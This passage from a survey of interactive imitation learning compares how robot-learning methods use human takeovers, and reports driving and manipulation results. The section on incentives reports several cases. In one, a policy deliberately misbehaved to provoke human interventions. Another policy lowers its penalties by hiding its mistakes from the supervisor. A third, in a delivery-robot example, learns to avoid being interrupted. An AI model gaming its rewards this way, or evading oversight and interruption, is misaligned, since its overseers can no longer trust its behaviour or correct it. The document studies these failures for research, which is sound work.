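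Poor corrections can severely reduce a policy's performance on a real robot. When Smith and colleagues used novices' corrections to train HG-DAgger policies to scoop almonds into a bag, full success fell to 0% in both rounds. With corrections from trained demonstrators, HG-DAgger reached 15% on the same task. The novices used a different control device, so inexperience may not explain the whole difference. Humanoid robots are harder to control, and *ROVE* (2026) assumes from the start that interventions on them are mixed in quality.

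Smith and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of the recorded actions from the effect of the states the robot visits. On a simulated coffee task, success after three rounds was 27% when training on their method's blend of human and policy commands, 23% when training on only the human's part of the blend, and 5% with HG-DAgger. By the third round, most of the gain over HG-DAgger seems to have come from the states the robot visited under blended control, although in the first two rounds training on the blended commands was clearly better than training on the human's commands alone.

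### Corrections as guidance for exploration

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a policy should treat human actions as suggestions to explore. Their reinforcement learning method, Q-OIL, adds a small reward b to every step the human takes. This makes the policy more likely to try what the person did, while the task reward determines whether it keeps doing so.

A bonus on human steps also makes the step just before the takeover look valuable, because reinforcement learning passes rewards backwards. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the future reward after each action, partly on the critic's own estimate for the next state. Suppose the bonus is b = 0.025 per step, γ = 0.99 and an intervention lasts 60 steps. If the policy has learned to act as the human did, the bonuses can add about 1.1 to the value of the last step before the takeover. That is more than the reward of 1 for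 completing the task, so the policy would learn to get into situations where the human has to take over.

Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. If r is the task reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and the policy's action there, their targets are:

- Task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Both targets use the task critic to estimate future value, and that critic is trained without the bonus. The optimistic critic therefore counts the bonus only at the human step, and the bonus doesn't raise the value of earlier steps. The policy learns to choose actions to which the optimistic critic assigns high values. Q-OIL also trains the policy with a masked imitation loss, computed only on human steps, but gives it a small weight of about 0.1.

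In simulation, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, it fell as the bonus grew.

Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger also learned, but less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because Q-OIL also learns from a task reward that HG-DAgger doesn't use.

Teegavarapu and colleagues report 10–50% higher success than other reinforcement-learning methods, and almost 30% less human effort, on three tasks with a physical arm. One person supervised the arm.

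They also used Q-OIL to learn small corrections to the actions of a pretrained vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. The baseline was reinforcement learning with the same imitation term but no bonus, so this is a closer test of the bonus:

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human share of training steps without bonus | Human share with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
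| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle results come from 30 attempts per method and the coffee results from only 10. The bonus seems useful, but unlike masked training, it requires a reward signal and a robot that can safely practise.

### What late takeovers leave out

Human labels begin at the takeover, so a late takeover shows the policy how to recover from an error but not how to avoid it. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek point out that late takeovers also take more of the supervisor's time, because the policy keeps making the same early error and the supervisor has to keep intervening until one takeover comes early enough to show how to correct it.

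If the human had taken over at step 3 instead of step 5, the drifting car's eight-step record would also have included a human left turn at 0.6 metres, while the car was still moving outwards.

The authors tested how much this matters with Humanoid, a simulated body that has to walk. It was too difficult for people to control, so the supervisor was a program with an expert policy. The program added up the squared differences between its own actions and the learner's over recent steps, and took over when the total passed a threshold. A higher threshold let more error accumulate and so produced a longer delay. Each HG-DAgger policy trained on the same amount of expert data:

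| Delay in the training data | Reward | Early terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3343 | 6.69 |

Reward fell by about a fifth from low to high delay, and early terminations tripled. The corrections came from an expert policy throughout, so worse corrections don't explain the drop. A person's delays would vary more and might also make the corrections harder.

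A later takeover worked better in Zhao and colleagues' drawer experiment, but their expert took over at a fixed time whether or not the robot had made a mistake. In the Humanoid experiment, errors triggered the takeovers. Together, the two results suggest that the best time to take over is soon after a mistake begins.

### Early methods for dealing with reaction delay

Researchers noticed this problem soon after HG-DAgger appeared. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2019) included the delay in their problem definition in *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*. In their definition, the human takes over at time t because of what the policy did at time t − k\*, where k\* is the unknown reaction delay. They proposed two ways to compensate for it.

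The first, Backtracking, relabels the steps before a takeover. It assumes that the policy's action was still good M steps earlier, and interpolates between that action and the human's first action to label the steps in between. In the drifting-car record, the policy steered straight at step 1 and the human steered 8° left at step 5. With M = 4, steps 2, 3 and 4 would get labels of 2°, 4° and 6° left, replacing the policy's 1° right, 1° right and straight.

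These labels would teach the policy to correct the drift early, which none of the recorded human steps do. But Backtracking only works if the right action changes smoothly. For example, interpolating between a bad grip and opening the gripper would not show a robot how to grip properly.

The second method splits the policy into two levels. The upper level predicts a sub-goal, a compressed description of where the car should be k steps from now, and the lower level chooses an action to get there. A late takeover changes what the car does now, but after a few more steps the human has probably brought it back to where it should be, so the delay affects the sub-goal less than the action. If k is too small, the policy only reacts to the present, and if k is too large, the lower level can't reach the sub-goal. Five steps, or 1.25 seconds, worked best of the values tested.

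Bi and colleagues tested both methods in the CARLA driving simulator. Training on every recorded step improved the car's driving for a few rounds and then stopped helping, much as unmasked training did in Mandlekar and colleagues' threading task. Combining the two new methods let the car drive farther between takeovers than any other approach tested, including training on human steps alone. The expert was partly a steering program, so the delays were not entirely human.

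### Learning a cost from late takeovers

Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), a method by Zhu, Meger and Dudek, uses a person's rough description of each delay. The delays in their driving experiments were unplanned. The supervisor sometimes missed the right moment, sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash.

LfDI first learns a cost function c(s, a), which estimates how bad each action is, and then trains the policy to avoid high costs:

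1. After a takeover, the supervisor rates how late it was. Level 1 means a minor mistake, level 2 a serious one that would soon cause a crash, level 3 an immediate danger, and level 4 a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent.
2. The method compares pairs of short stretches of driving, one that ended in a takeover and one that didn't. It learns that the first had the higher total cost, provided its level was at least as high as the other's.
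3. To fix the scale, the method adds random noise to human actions and trains the cost function to output the size of the noise.
4. The policy then trains with the loss c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a\*‖², where a\* is the human's action. The first term applies to every state and the second only to states with human actions. (The full loss also has a small penalty on large weights.)

Step 2 has this condition because a level also represents how much error the supervisor was tolerating. If a takeover came at level 3 and another stretch had no takeover at level 2, the stretch with the takeover must have had more accumulated error. If the takeover came at level 1 and the other stretch had no takeover at level 3, either could have had more error, so the method doesn't compare them.

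The second term of the loss is ordinary masked imitation. The first term provides a training signal at the steps the mask leaves out. At step 2 of the drifting-car record, for example, there is no human action to copy, but the cost function can assign a higher cost to steering 1° right than to steering 2° left. Training then shifts the policy toward steering left, without making it copy its old action.

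People supervised three simulated driving tasks, with these results:

| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance travelled | 509.5 | 927.7 |
| Highway | Runs ended by a driving error | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Runs completed | 61.2% | 72.2% |
| Roundabout | Runs ended by a driving error | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Intersection | Runs completed | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| Intersection | Runs ended by a driving error | 44.9% | 39.9% |

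The highway task showed by far the largest gain and had the most data, with over 2,200 interventions. Expert Intervention Learning, a method by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, learns from both takeovers and their absence. On the highway task, its cost function led to a driving error in every run, probably because late takeovers made it count bad steps as good.

Part of LfDI's advantage came from extra runs without a supervisor, in which the method automatically assigned level 4 to any driving error. Without them, 50% of highway tests ended in an error, so those runs don't account for most of the gap. Replacing the supervisor's ratings with the approximate level the supervisor had been asked to aim for raised the error rate to 58%. Combining several cost functions lowered the rate to 28%, but with the same combination and without the noise-based step that fixes the scale, it was 99%.

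Intervening sooner may still improve results more than using a better algorithm. On the high-delay Humanoid data, LfDI raised the reward from 3344 to 3863, but plain HG-DAgger scored 4165 when the expert took over promptly.

### What this means for simulated supervisors

Researchers often use simulated supervisors because people are slow and expensive, but the choice of supervisor can change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their success under human supervision, then repeated the experiment with three simulated supervisors. One took over at random, one responded to bad actions, and one used the recent-progress rule with imperfect corrections. Only the third produced the same ranking as human supervision. The supervisor that responded to bad actions favoured HG-DAgger.

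The perfect match is limited evidence because three of the six methods were close variants of one another and the human ranking came from four people on two tasks. But the quality of the corrections had a similar effect. HG-DAgger was competitive with the other methods when the simulated supervisor was perfect, and it fell behind when the supervisor often failed at the task.

Li and colleagues' simulations therefore probably overstate the advantage of masking when people supervise. Ai and colleagues' simulations may also overstate it, but less, because only the corrections were automated. Masking could still do better with human data, as it did in Li and colleagues' small tomato-picking trial.

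Delay can matter even more for methods that learn from the timing of takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tested RLIF, which treats each takeover as a penalty, on a simulated moon-landing task. RLIF succeeded 62% of the time with no delay and about 1% with a delay of 32 steps. A method that also kept the policy close to its starting behaviour stayed at about 99%. Comparing methods at one fixed delay could therefore be misleading, and testing each at several delays and with corrections of varying quality would be safer.

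A simulated supervisor may make different mistakes from a person, even if it is fitted to human data. Teegavarapu and colleagues took their simulated corrections from a partly trained reinforcement-learning policy that succeeded about 50–70% of the time. That matches people's success rate, but a person might grasp an object from the opposite side, which such a policy may not do.

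## Experiments that use model steps as ratings, costs or rewards

A person supervising a robot constantly decides whether to take over, but a masked loss uses only what the person does after taking over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues objected to this in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They argue that the robot's action was probably good enough if the supervisor left it alone, and that the robot probably did something wrong just before a takeover. A training method can use both kinds of evidence without copying the robot's actions, as Learning from Delayed Intervention does with its learned cost. Other methods use scores, probabilities, rewards or preferences, and they differ in how much they rely on the absence of a takeover.

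### Scoring steps as good enough or bad

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, train a function Q(s, a) that gives each action in each state a score. Lower scores are better, and the policy takes the action with the lowest one. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), sorts the recorded steps into three classes, each with its own constraint:

- Good-enough steps are model steps that were not soon followed by a takeover. Their score must not exceed a threshold: Q(s, a) ≤ B.
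- Bad steps are the last few model steps before a takeover. Their score must exceed the threshold: Q(s, a) > B.
- Intervention steps are the human's. The human's action must score lower than every alternative: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for all a′ ≠ a.

The first human steps after a takeover can also count as bad, because the robot is still in a poor state even if the human's action is the right one to copy. In the drifting-car record, a three-step window before the takeover makes steps 2 to 4 bad. Steps 5 to 7 are intervention steps, and steps 1 and 8 are good enough.

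These constraints approximate an objective with two terms:

minimise E[ 1{(s, π(s)) is not good enough} ] + λ · E[ 1{π(s) ≠ π_H(s)} ]

The first term averages over the states the policy reaches by itself and penalises leaving the good-enough region. The second term, the only one in masked training, averages over the states the human passes through after taking over and penalises actions that differ from the human's.

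To make the problem easier to solve, Spencer and colleagues replace each constraint with a hinge loss, which is zero when the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation. For a good-enough step, the loss is max(0, Q(s, a) − B). At step 1, driving straight only has to score below B, so the policy doesn't have to copy that action and can steer 1° left if that scores lower. For a bad step, the loss is max(0, B − Q(s, a)), which raises the score of steering right at step 2, whereas Sirius would only give that step zero weight.

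The method has a guarantee similar to DAgger's. After N rounds, at least one of the learned policies has an expected loss, on the states it reaches itself, of at most

ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single set of parameters in hindsight, and γ_N is the average regret. As with DAgger, a strongly convex loss makes γ_N shrink towards zero. Hinge losses on a linear score are not strongly convex, so they would need an extra term, such as a penalty on large weights, to meet this condition.

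The guarantee also depends on the labels, because it assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the robot leaves the good-enough region. If the supervisor is late and some bad steps fall outside the window, a policy can have a low loss and still drive badly.

The same theorem, applied to the human steps alone, implies that masked training learns to imitate the human's recoveries, but it does not establish how often the policy will need them. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. At the start, the robot can go left or right. Going left leads to a second choice, where the human always takes over and goes left. A policy that goes left both times matches the human's recorded action, so its masked loss is zero, but the human has to intervene in every run. A policy that goes right at the start also has a masked loss of zero and never needs help. The threshold terms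 give the first policy a penalty of 2 and the second a penalty of 0.

The example works only because the data contain no demonstration of the first choice. HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations would show the human going right, so the objection is strongest in states those demonstrations don't cover.

### EIL in driving tests

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a car one-tenth of normal size. At each step, the car chose among 64 preset manoeuvres, using a score based on a few features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The last 15 steps before each takeover counted as bad. In simulation, EIL learned from fewer human steps and fewer total steps than HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger here amounted to EIL without the threshold terms, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of those terms.

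With a human supervisor and the physical car, the results for a sharp right turn were mixed:

| Training | Human steps until no collisions | Total steps until no collisions | Jerkiness of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many steps as EIL, but it weaved. Its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human's, which measured 0.0114. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to a dataset of mostly abrupt recoveries. The threshold terms let the smooth driving before a takeover affect the policy too.

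EIL has done badly in other researchers' driving tests. In the highway experiment, its cost function led to an error in every run. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) used EIL as a baseline in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with people supervising. After 10,000 steps, 69% of them taken by humans, EIL reached the destination in 1% of tests, compared with 23% for Intervention Weighted Regression. The MetaDrive policy receives 259 numbers and chooses continuous steering and acceleration, which is much harder than scoring 64 manoeuvres with a few well-chosen features.

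### Modelling the decision to take over

EIL treats every step as clearly acceptable or clearly not. MILE, the method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, instead estimates how likely the human was to intervene. It assumes that people take over when their own action would be considerably better than what they *expect* the robot to do, since they can't see its next action in advance:

P(takeover | s) = E_{a∼π_H}[ Φ( log π_H(a | s) − E_{a′∼π̂}[log π_H(a′ | s)] − c ) ]

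The human's policy is π_H, and π̂ is the human's mental model of the robot. If people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, the difference between the two logarithms measures how much better one action is than another. The constant c represents the effort of intervening, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability.

One neural network represents π_H and is also the robot's new policy, and a second represents π̂. Half of the training loss is the ordinary masked loss. The other half is −log P(takeover) when an intervention starts and while it continues, and −log(1 − P(takeover)) at all other steps, so the model steps affect training through the human's decision not to intervene.

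Suppose the only options are left and straight, c is 1, and the human expects the robot to go straight but doesn't take over. The table compares MILE's loss for this non-intervention with the loss for copying the robot's action:

| Policy's probability of going straight | MILE's loss | Loss for copying "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.67 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.11 |

MILE strongly discourages the policy from rating going straight as much worse than turning left, because the human should have intervened if it were. Once the policy rates the two actions about equally, MILE has little further effect, whereas copying keeps pushing the policy towards going straight.

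Another possible reason the human did not intervene is that they expected the robot to turn left. Training could then lower the loss by changing the mental model instead of the policy. In the physical experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık reduce this ambiguity by initializing the mental model from three robot runs they had shown participants.

In those experiments, a person supervised a robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm started with a policy that could not do the task, and each round added three runs with interventions. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while HG-DAgger and the weighted methods barely improved. None of the methods had extra demonstrations during this training, which made this a hard test for a masked loss.

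MILE's earlier simulated gains are less convincing, because the programmed supervisor intervened according to the same formula that MILE assumes. A study with ten people offers some support for the formula, which predicted their takeovers better than a plain neural network did and better than always predicting no takeover. But the formula uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot fails in a recoverable way.

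### Takeovers as penalties

Reinforcement learning can use the timing of takeovers without a detailed model of the supervisor. In RLIF, Luo and colleagues give a reward of −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. A critic then estimates the value of each step from

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's action there. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at step 4 of the car's record lowers the value of step 3 by 0.99 and of step 2 by 0.98. Driving straight at step 1 also comes before the takeover, but the car usually drives straight without needing help. If that action leads to such a takeover one time in 20, its average penalty is only about 0.05. The critic can therefore learn which early actions tend to cause trouble, without a fixed window of bad steps.

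Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with HG-DAgger on several simulated tasks, including one where a robotic hand rotates a pen. Programmed supervisors of different skill either took over for a reason or at random. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Supervisor's skill | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | HG-DAgger, takeovers after large disagreements | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
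|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88 | 73 | 43 | 74 |
| About 40% | 81 | 60 | 34 | 29 |
| About 10% | 64 | 29 | 28 | 9 |

RLIF has a large advantage when the supervisor acts badly but takes over at the right times. The first two result columns aren't perfectly matched, because their takeover rules differ. When a skilled supervisor took over at random, HG-DAgger did much better, because the supervisor's actions were still worth copying but the timing contained no information.

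On a simulated walking task, Luo and colleagues varied the supervisor's judgement separately from its skill. On a scale where 100 is the reference expert's score, RLIF scored 103 when a very weak supervisor used an accurate value estimate to decide when to take over, and 34 when the estimate was poor. A person who can recognise bad driving but can't drive well might therefore be a good supervisor for RLIF but a poor one for masked training.

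Luo and colleagues' bound on the learned policy's shortfall agrees with this:

V* − V^π ≤ min(V* − V^ref, V* − V^H) + δε / (1 − γ)

This bound is the same as the paper's bound for DAgger-style methods except for V^ref, the value of the policy that the supervisor uses as a standard for judging the robot. The bound improves if that policy performs better than the supervisor. It assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy for the takeover reward, and that the supervisor is more likely than not to take over after a sufficiently poor action.

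### Spreading human labels to the model's steps

Proxy value propagation, the method in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, also trains a critic, but it sets some of the values directly. During an intervention, the system records both the human's action and the action the policy would have taken. It trains the critic towards these values:

- Human's action: Q(s, a_H) = +1
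- Policy's rejected action: Q(s, a_π) = −1
- Every recorded step, including the model's own: Q(s, a) = γ · max Q(s′, a′), with no reward

The last rule values model steps by where they led. Suppose the human turned 8° left at step 5, where the policy would have gone straight. For continuous actions, the underlying algorithm uses the policy's current choice in place of the maximum, so the value of the action at step 4 depends on what the policy would now do at step 5. That value is close to −0.99 while the policy would still go straight, but rises towards +0.99 once it has learned to turn left. The method therefore stops discouraging the drift after the policy learns to recover from it. This gives the policy less incentive to avoid the drift than RLIF does, because RLIF keeps the recorded penalty in the data.

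In CARLA, the success rate was 73% with the model's own exploration in the training data and 33% without it. In MetaDrive, removing the rule that spreads the values lowered the success rate from 86% to 22%. HG-DAgger reached only 4.5% in MetaDrive, even with more than twice as much human data. The paper gives no measure of variation for the HG-DAgger result or the versions with parts removed, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but they are all large and favor the full method.

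*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* uses a similar critic to decide when the robot should ask for help. The method, AIM, reverses the signs, so the critic's target is −1 for the human's action and +1 for a policy action that differs from it by more than a set amount. The target for the model's own steps is again γ · max Q(s′, a′). The robot asks for help when the value of its action is in about the top 5% of values for its own past states. The policy still trains with a masked loss, so the model's steps affect where the human gives labels but not what the policy copies.

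In MetaDrive, with a programmed expert and a budget of 2,000 expert steps, AIM reached 82% success, compared with 57% when the values were not spread to the model steps. HG-DAgger reached 61%, but its budget included the time the expert spent watching, so it received about 900 expert actions, while AIM received about 1,900. The comparison between the two versions of AIM is therefore better evidence than the comparison with HG-DAgger that model steps can be useful even when they remain masked in the policy's loss.

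### Preferences between two actions

The method by Cai and colleagues uses the rejected action as a negative example. The supervisor sees a prediction of where the robot will be over the next second if it continues with its current action, and can take over before the robot gets there. After a takeover, the method assumes that the human's action a_H would also have been better than the robot's action a_π in the first few predicted states. For each such state s̃, it adds this term to the ordinary masked loss:

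−log σ( β log π(a_H | s̃) − β log π(a_π | s̃) )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the two actions. The loss falls when the policy makes the human's action more likely relative to the robot's. The loss doesn't include model steps that the supervisor accepted.

Using more predicted states covers more of the situations the policy might reach, but the human's action is less likely to be right in the later ones. For example, a slight left turn that is enough now may be too little half a second later. In MetaDrive, four predicted states, or 0.4 seconds, worked best.

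A test with a programmed expert and 10,000 total steps shows how much each part contributed:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Masked loss only | 42% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |
| Copying the human's action in the predicted states | 36% |
| Both losses, with a random action in place of the rejected one | 38% |
| Both losses | 81% |

Applying the human's action to more states did not help by itself. Results improved only when training also contrasted that action with the robot's actual mistake, which is direct evidence that a model's action can be useful as an example of what to avoid. With people supervising, the full method reached 76%, compared with 46% for proxy value propagation. All of these tests were in simulation.

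The preference term mostly teaches the policy how to act in states beyond the takeover. If the policy also learns to avoid trouble, the preview is probably a large part of the reason, since it lets people intervene earlier.

### When no intervention does not mean approval

The absence of a takeover is stronger evidence that an action was good when the supervisor catches more mistakes. Suppose 10% of a policy's actions are bad and the supervisor takes over only for bad ones. If the supervisor catches 90% of the bad actions, 1.1% of the actions left in the record are bad. That share rises to 5.3% if the supervisor catches half, and to 9.1% if the supervisor catches one in ten. At 9.1%, close to the original 10%, the absence of a takeover is almost no evidence that an action was good.

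A missed mistake affects each method differently:

| Method | Effect of a bad action that the supervisor misses |
|---|---|
| EIL | Training pushes its score into the acceptable range. |
| MILE | Training makes the action the human expected look more acceptable, unless the mental model changes instead. |
| RLIF | The action gets a reward of 0, the highest available, although a later takeover can still lower its value. |
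| Proxy value propagation and AIM | The action gets no direct label, and its value depends on what follows. |
| Preference learning | The action has no effect on the policy's loss. |

EIL is the most exposed, which may partly explain its poor results with late supervisors. Spencer and colleagues varied how tolerant their simulated supervisor was and found that moderate tolerance worked best. A supervisor who intervened too readily used many human steps, and one who rarely intervened gave the robot too little to learn from.

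In another simulation, a driving game, the supervisor judged similar-looking situations inconsistently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early. Masked training never treats a missed mistake as approved, but inconsistent supervision can still harm it because the takeovers determine which states get human labels.

The paper on proxy value propagation assumes an attentive supervisor and shows how missed mistakes add up during training. Let κ be the average rate of bad actions that the supervisor lets through, ε the human's own error rate and ψ the share of steps under human control. The expected discounted number of bad actions is then at most

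(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With κ = 1%, ε = 2%, ψ = 37% and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.74, and missed mistakes account for 1 of that. As the policy improves and takeovers become rarer, ψ falls and the missed mistakes make up a larger share. (The bound covers only supervised training, not what the policy does alone afterwards.)

Trust could make κ grow over time. People who have watched a robot work well for an hour may pay less attention, so takeovers can become rarer even if the policy hasn't improved. Spencer and colleagues leave the effect of trust to future work. A supervisor may also see a mistake and deliberately wait, as experienced operators did when they gave a stuck robot time to free itself. Late takeovers are a problem for RLIF too, as the tests with a long reaction delay showed.

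A second person could review a random sample of the steps without takeovers. This would give a rough estimate of κ before anyone trains on the assumption that those steps were acceptable.

### Incentives to avoid or provoke takeovers

A masked loss does not reward the policy for either avoiding or causing a takeover. RLIF rewards avoidance by penalizing takeovers, which is useful when takeovers follow mistakes.

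Rewarding the human's steps can encourage the policy to provoke interventions, a problem that Q-OIL avoids with its two critics. In an early experiment for proxy value propagation, every human step earned a reward of +1. The policy kept misbehaving so that people stayed in control, and it failed to learn the task however much they helped. Proxy value propagation instead sets the value itself to +1, which stops the rewards from adding up over a long intervention.

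Takeovers can also affect a learner that gets no reward or penalty for them. Orseau and Armstrong analysed this effect in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016). *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, under their definition, a learner is safely interruptible if it can still learn a policy that would be optimal without further interruptions. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, meets this definition if it explores enough.

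The reason is Q-learning's target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which uses the value of the best next action even if a human then does something else. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action actually taken. Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 points on a route past its charging dock and 8 on another route, but on half its trips past the dock, its supervisor parks it there because the working day is over, and it earns nothing. Sarsa's estimate for the first route falls towards 5, so the robot learns to take the second. Q-learning's estimate stays near 10, as long as the robot completes the first route often enough to learn its value.

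RLIF lacks this protection by design, because its reward includes the takeover. It would teach the delivery robot to avoid the dock even if it used Q-learning. A masked loss would instead teach the robot to park there, since every human step at the dock is a parking step. An engineer can prevent both errors by recording why each takeover happened and excluding those unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

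A policy can also reduce its takeover penalties by making mistakes that the supervisor is less likely to notice, instead of making fewer mistakes. If the supervisor tolerates a robot that stands still, standing still earns the maximum reward. Luo and colleagues' value-based simulated supervisors compared the robot's actions directly with their own, so few mistakes were likely to go unnoticed, but a person watching through one camera can miss much more.

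## Trials on physical robots with large pretrained policies

Most of the experiments so far used small policies, simulators or both. Many robotics teams now start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that maps images and an instruction to actions. They fine-tune it on a few dozen to a few hundred demonstrations before the first supervised runs.

These teams treat the model's steps in different ways. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discards everything the robot did before the last takeover. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weight the model's steps by their estimated value. *ROVE* labels each step as good or bad and gives the policy that label as an input, as does π\*0.6, a model that the company Physical Intelligence presented in late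 2025. Earlier, *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) let people correct a robot in words while the model still chose the movements.

| System | Rule for the model's steps | Tasks | Comparison with masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-H, Belkhale and colleagues | Drops the movements the model chose during a correction | Eight kitchen and tabletop tasks | No masked baseline, but one version also copies those movements |
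| π\*0.6 | Labels them good or bad by estimated value | Phone assembly, in a reimplementation by Yang and colleagues | 70%, against 55% for copying successful data, which may include model steps |
| DexHiL, Han and colleagues | Drops those before the last takeover | Pulling out a tissue, grasping a plush toy | 95% and 65%, against 80% and 20% without extra weight on corrections |
| HABC, Fang and colleagues | Weights those in successful unassisted stretches by value | Three two-armed tasks with soft objects | 60%, 78% and 22%; masked training did worse than demonstrations alone on two of the tasks |
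| *ROVE* | Labels them good or bad by value, like the human's | Erasing a whiteboard, putting bread in a toaster | Better than HG-DAgger, which did worse than demonstrations alone on both tasks |
| ALOE, Yang and colleagues | Weights them by value, like the human's | Four two-armed tasks | 59–95%, against 43–82% for copying successful data |

None of the 2026 papers compares two policies that differ only in whether the model's steps are in the loss. The older RT-H experiments come closest to that comparison.

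### Correcting a robot in words

For each action, RT-H first predicts a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", and then predicts the movement from the phrase, the task and the camera image. A supervisor can type a different phrase, which the model turns into a movement. Each step of a correction therefore contains a phrase chosen by the human and a movement predicted by the model.

Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, then trained one version of the model on only the corrected phrases and another on both the phrases and the movements. Both did better than the original model over ten trials per task. But training on the phrases alone was safer, because training on the movements as well sometimes damaged the policy. The model had apparently chosen some bad movements during corrections, even in episodes that succeeded.

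In the same study, copying human corrections made RT-2, an earlier model without the phrase stage, perform worse. The researchers collected the corrections by remote control and trained the model with IWR. Its success rate fell from 25% to 13% (from about 20 successes in 80 trials to about 10). They attribute the drop to the small amount of data, the single round of correction, and human movements that differed too much from the original training data. Corrections in words avoid that last problem because the model still produces the movements.

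IWR also trains on the model's steps, so this result doesn't show which actions hurt performance. In 2021, Google's BC-Z had already used a mixture of demonstrations and interventions to train a policy for many tasks.

### Keeping only the end of a corrected run

DexHiL controls a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. Han and colleagues began with 30 demonstrations per task and added ten corrected runs per task in each of three rounds. They kept only the part of each corrected run from the last human takeover to the end of the task. They argue that runs with several takeovers are incoherent and that the model's actions before a takeover are likely to be mistakes.

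This rule removes more than a masked loss would. If a person corrects how the hand approaches the tissue and later corrects the pinch, only the second correction remains. But if the person hands back control after the last takeover, the rule as described keeps the model's final steps.

The training loss then gives half of its total weight to the corrections. One baseline left out what the paper calls the "intervention-aware mechanism", and another added ten ordinary demonstrations per task in each round. These are the successes in 20 trials:

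| Task and training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, DexHiL | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Tissue, without the mechanism | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Tissue, more demonstrations | 2 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Toy, DexHiL | 0 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Toy, without the mechanism | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Toy, more demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

DexHiL's lead of nine successes on the toy task is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead of three on the tissue task easily could be. Without the extra weight, corrections were about as useful as ordinary demonstrations on one task and perhaps less useful on the other. Mandlekar and colleagues found much the same in simulation.

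A correction takes about 3 seconds and a demonstration about 10, so after the first round each task has 300 seconds of demonstrations and 30 seconds of corrections. Giving each group half of the loss makes a second of correction count ten times as much as a second of demonstration. By the third round, the ratio has fallen to a little over three.

The paper mainly uses the missing mechanism's name to refer to this weighting, and doesn't specify whether the baseline also kept the earlier parts of each run. If both versions discarded them, the comparison tests only the weighting. If the baseline kept them, it tests the weighting and the filter together. The comparison doesn't test the filter alone in either case.

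Han and colleagues also report that DexHiL needed 35% less human labour than the demonstration baseline, 13 minutes instead of 20. Those totals match the time people spent controlling the robot and seem to leave out the time they spent watching it.

### Deciding what the policy gets credit for

When a person rescues a failing run, its success is not evidence that the policy acted well. A training method that judges every step by the run's outcome will reward the mistakes that led to the takeover. If the run fails despite the person's help, the method will penalise the person's corrections.

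In HABC, Fang and colleagues record who was in control and use this to decide which steps to label. They label a whole run as a success or failure only if nobody intervened. In other runs, they label only what the policy did by itself after the last intervention. The steps before a takeover get no label, so they apparently don't affect the policy's loss.

The labels train two estimates. One is the probability p of eventual success from the current state. The other is the number n of steps still needed, which the method learns from successful data only, including successful interventions. A model step from a successful labelled stretch then gets this weight, before a final scaling that makes the average weight 1:

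g = 1 + tanh( (1 − p) · A_v + p · A_e )

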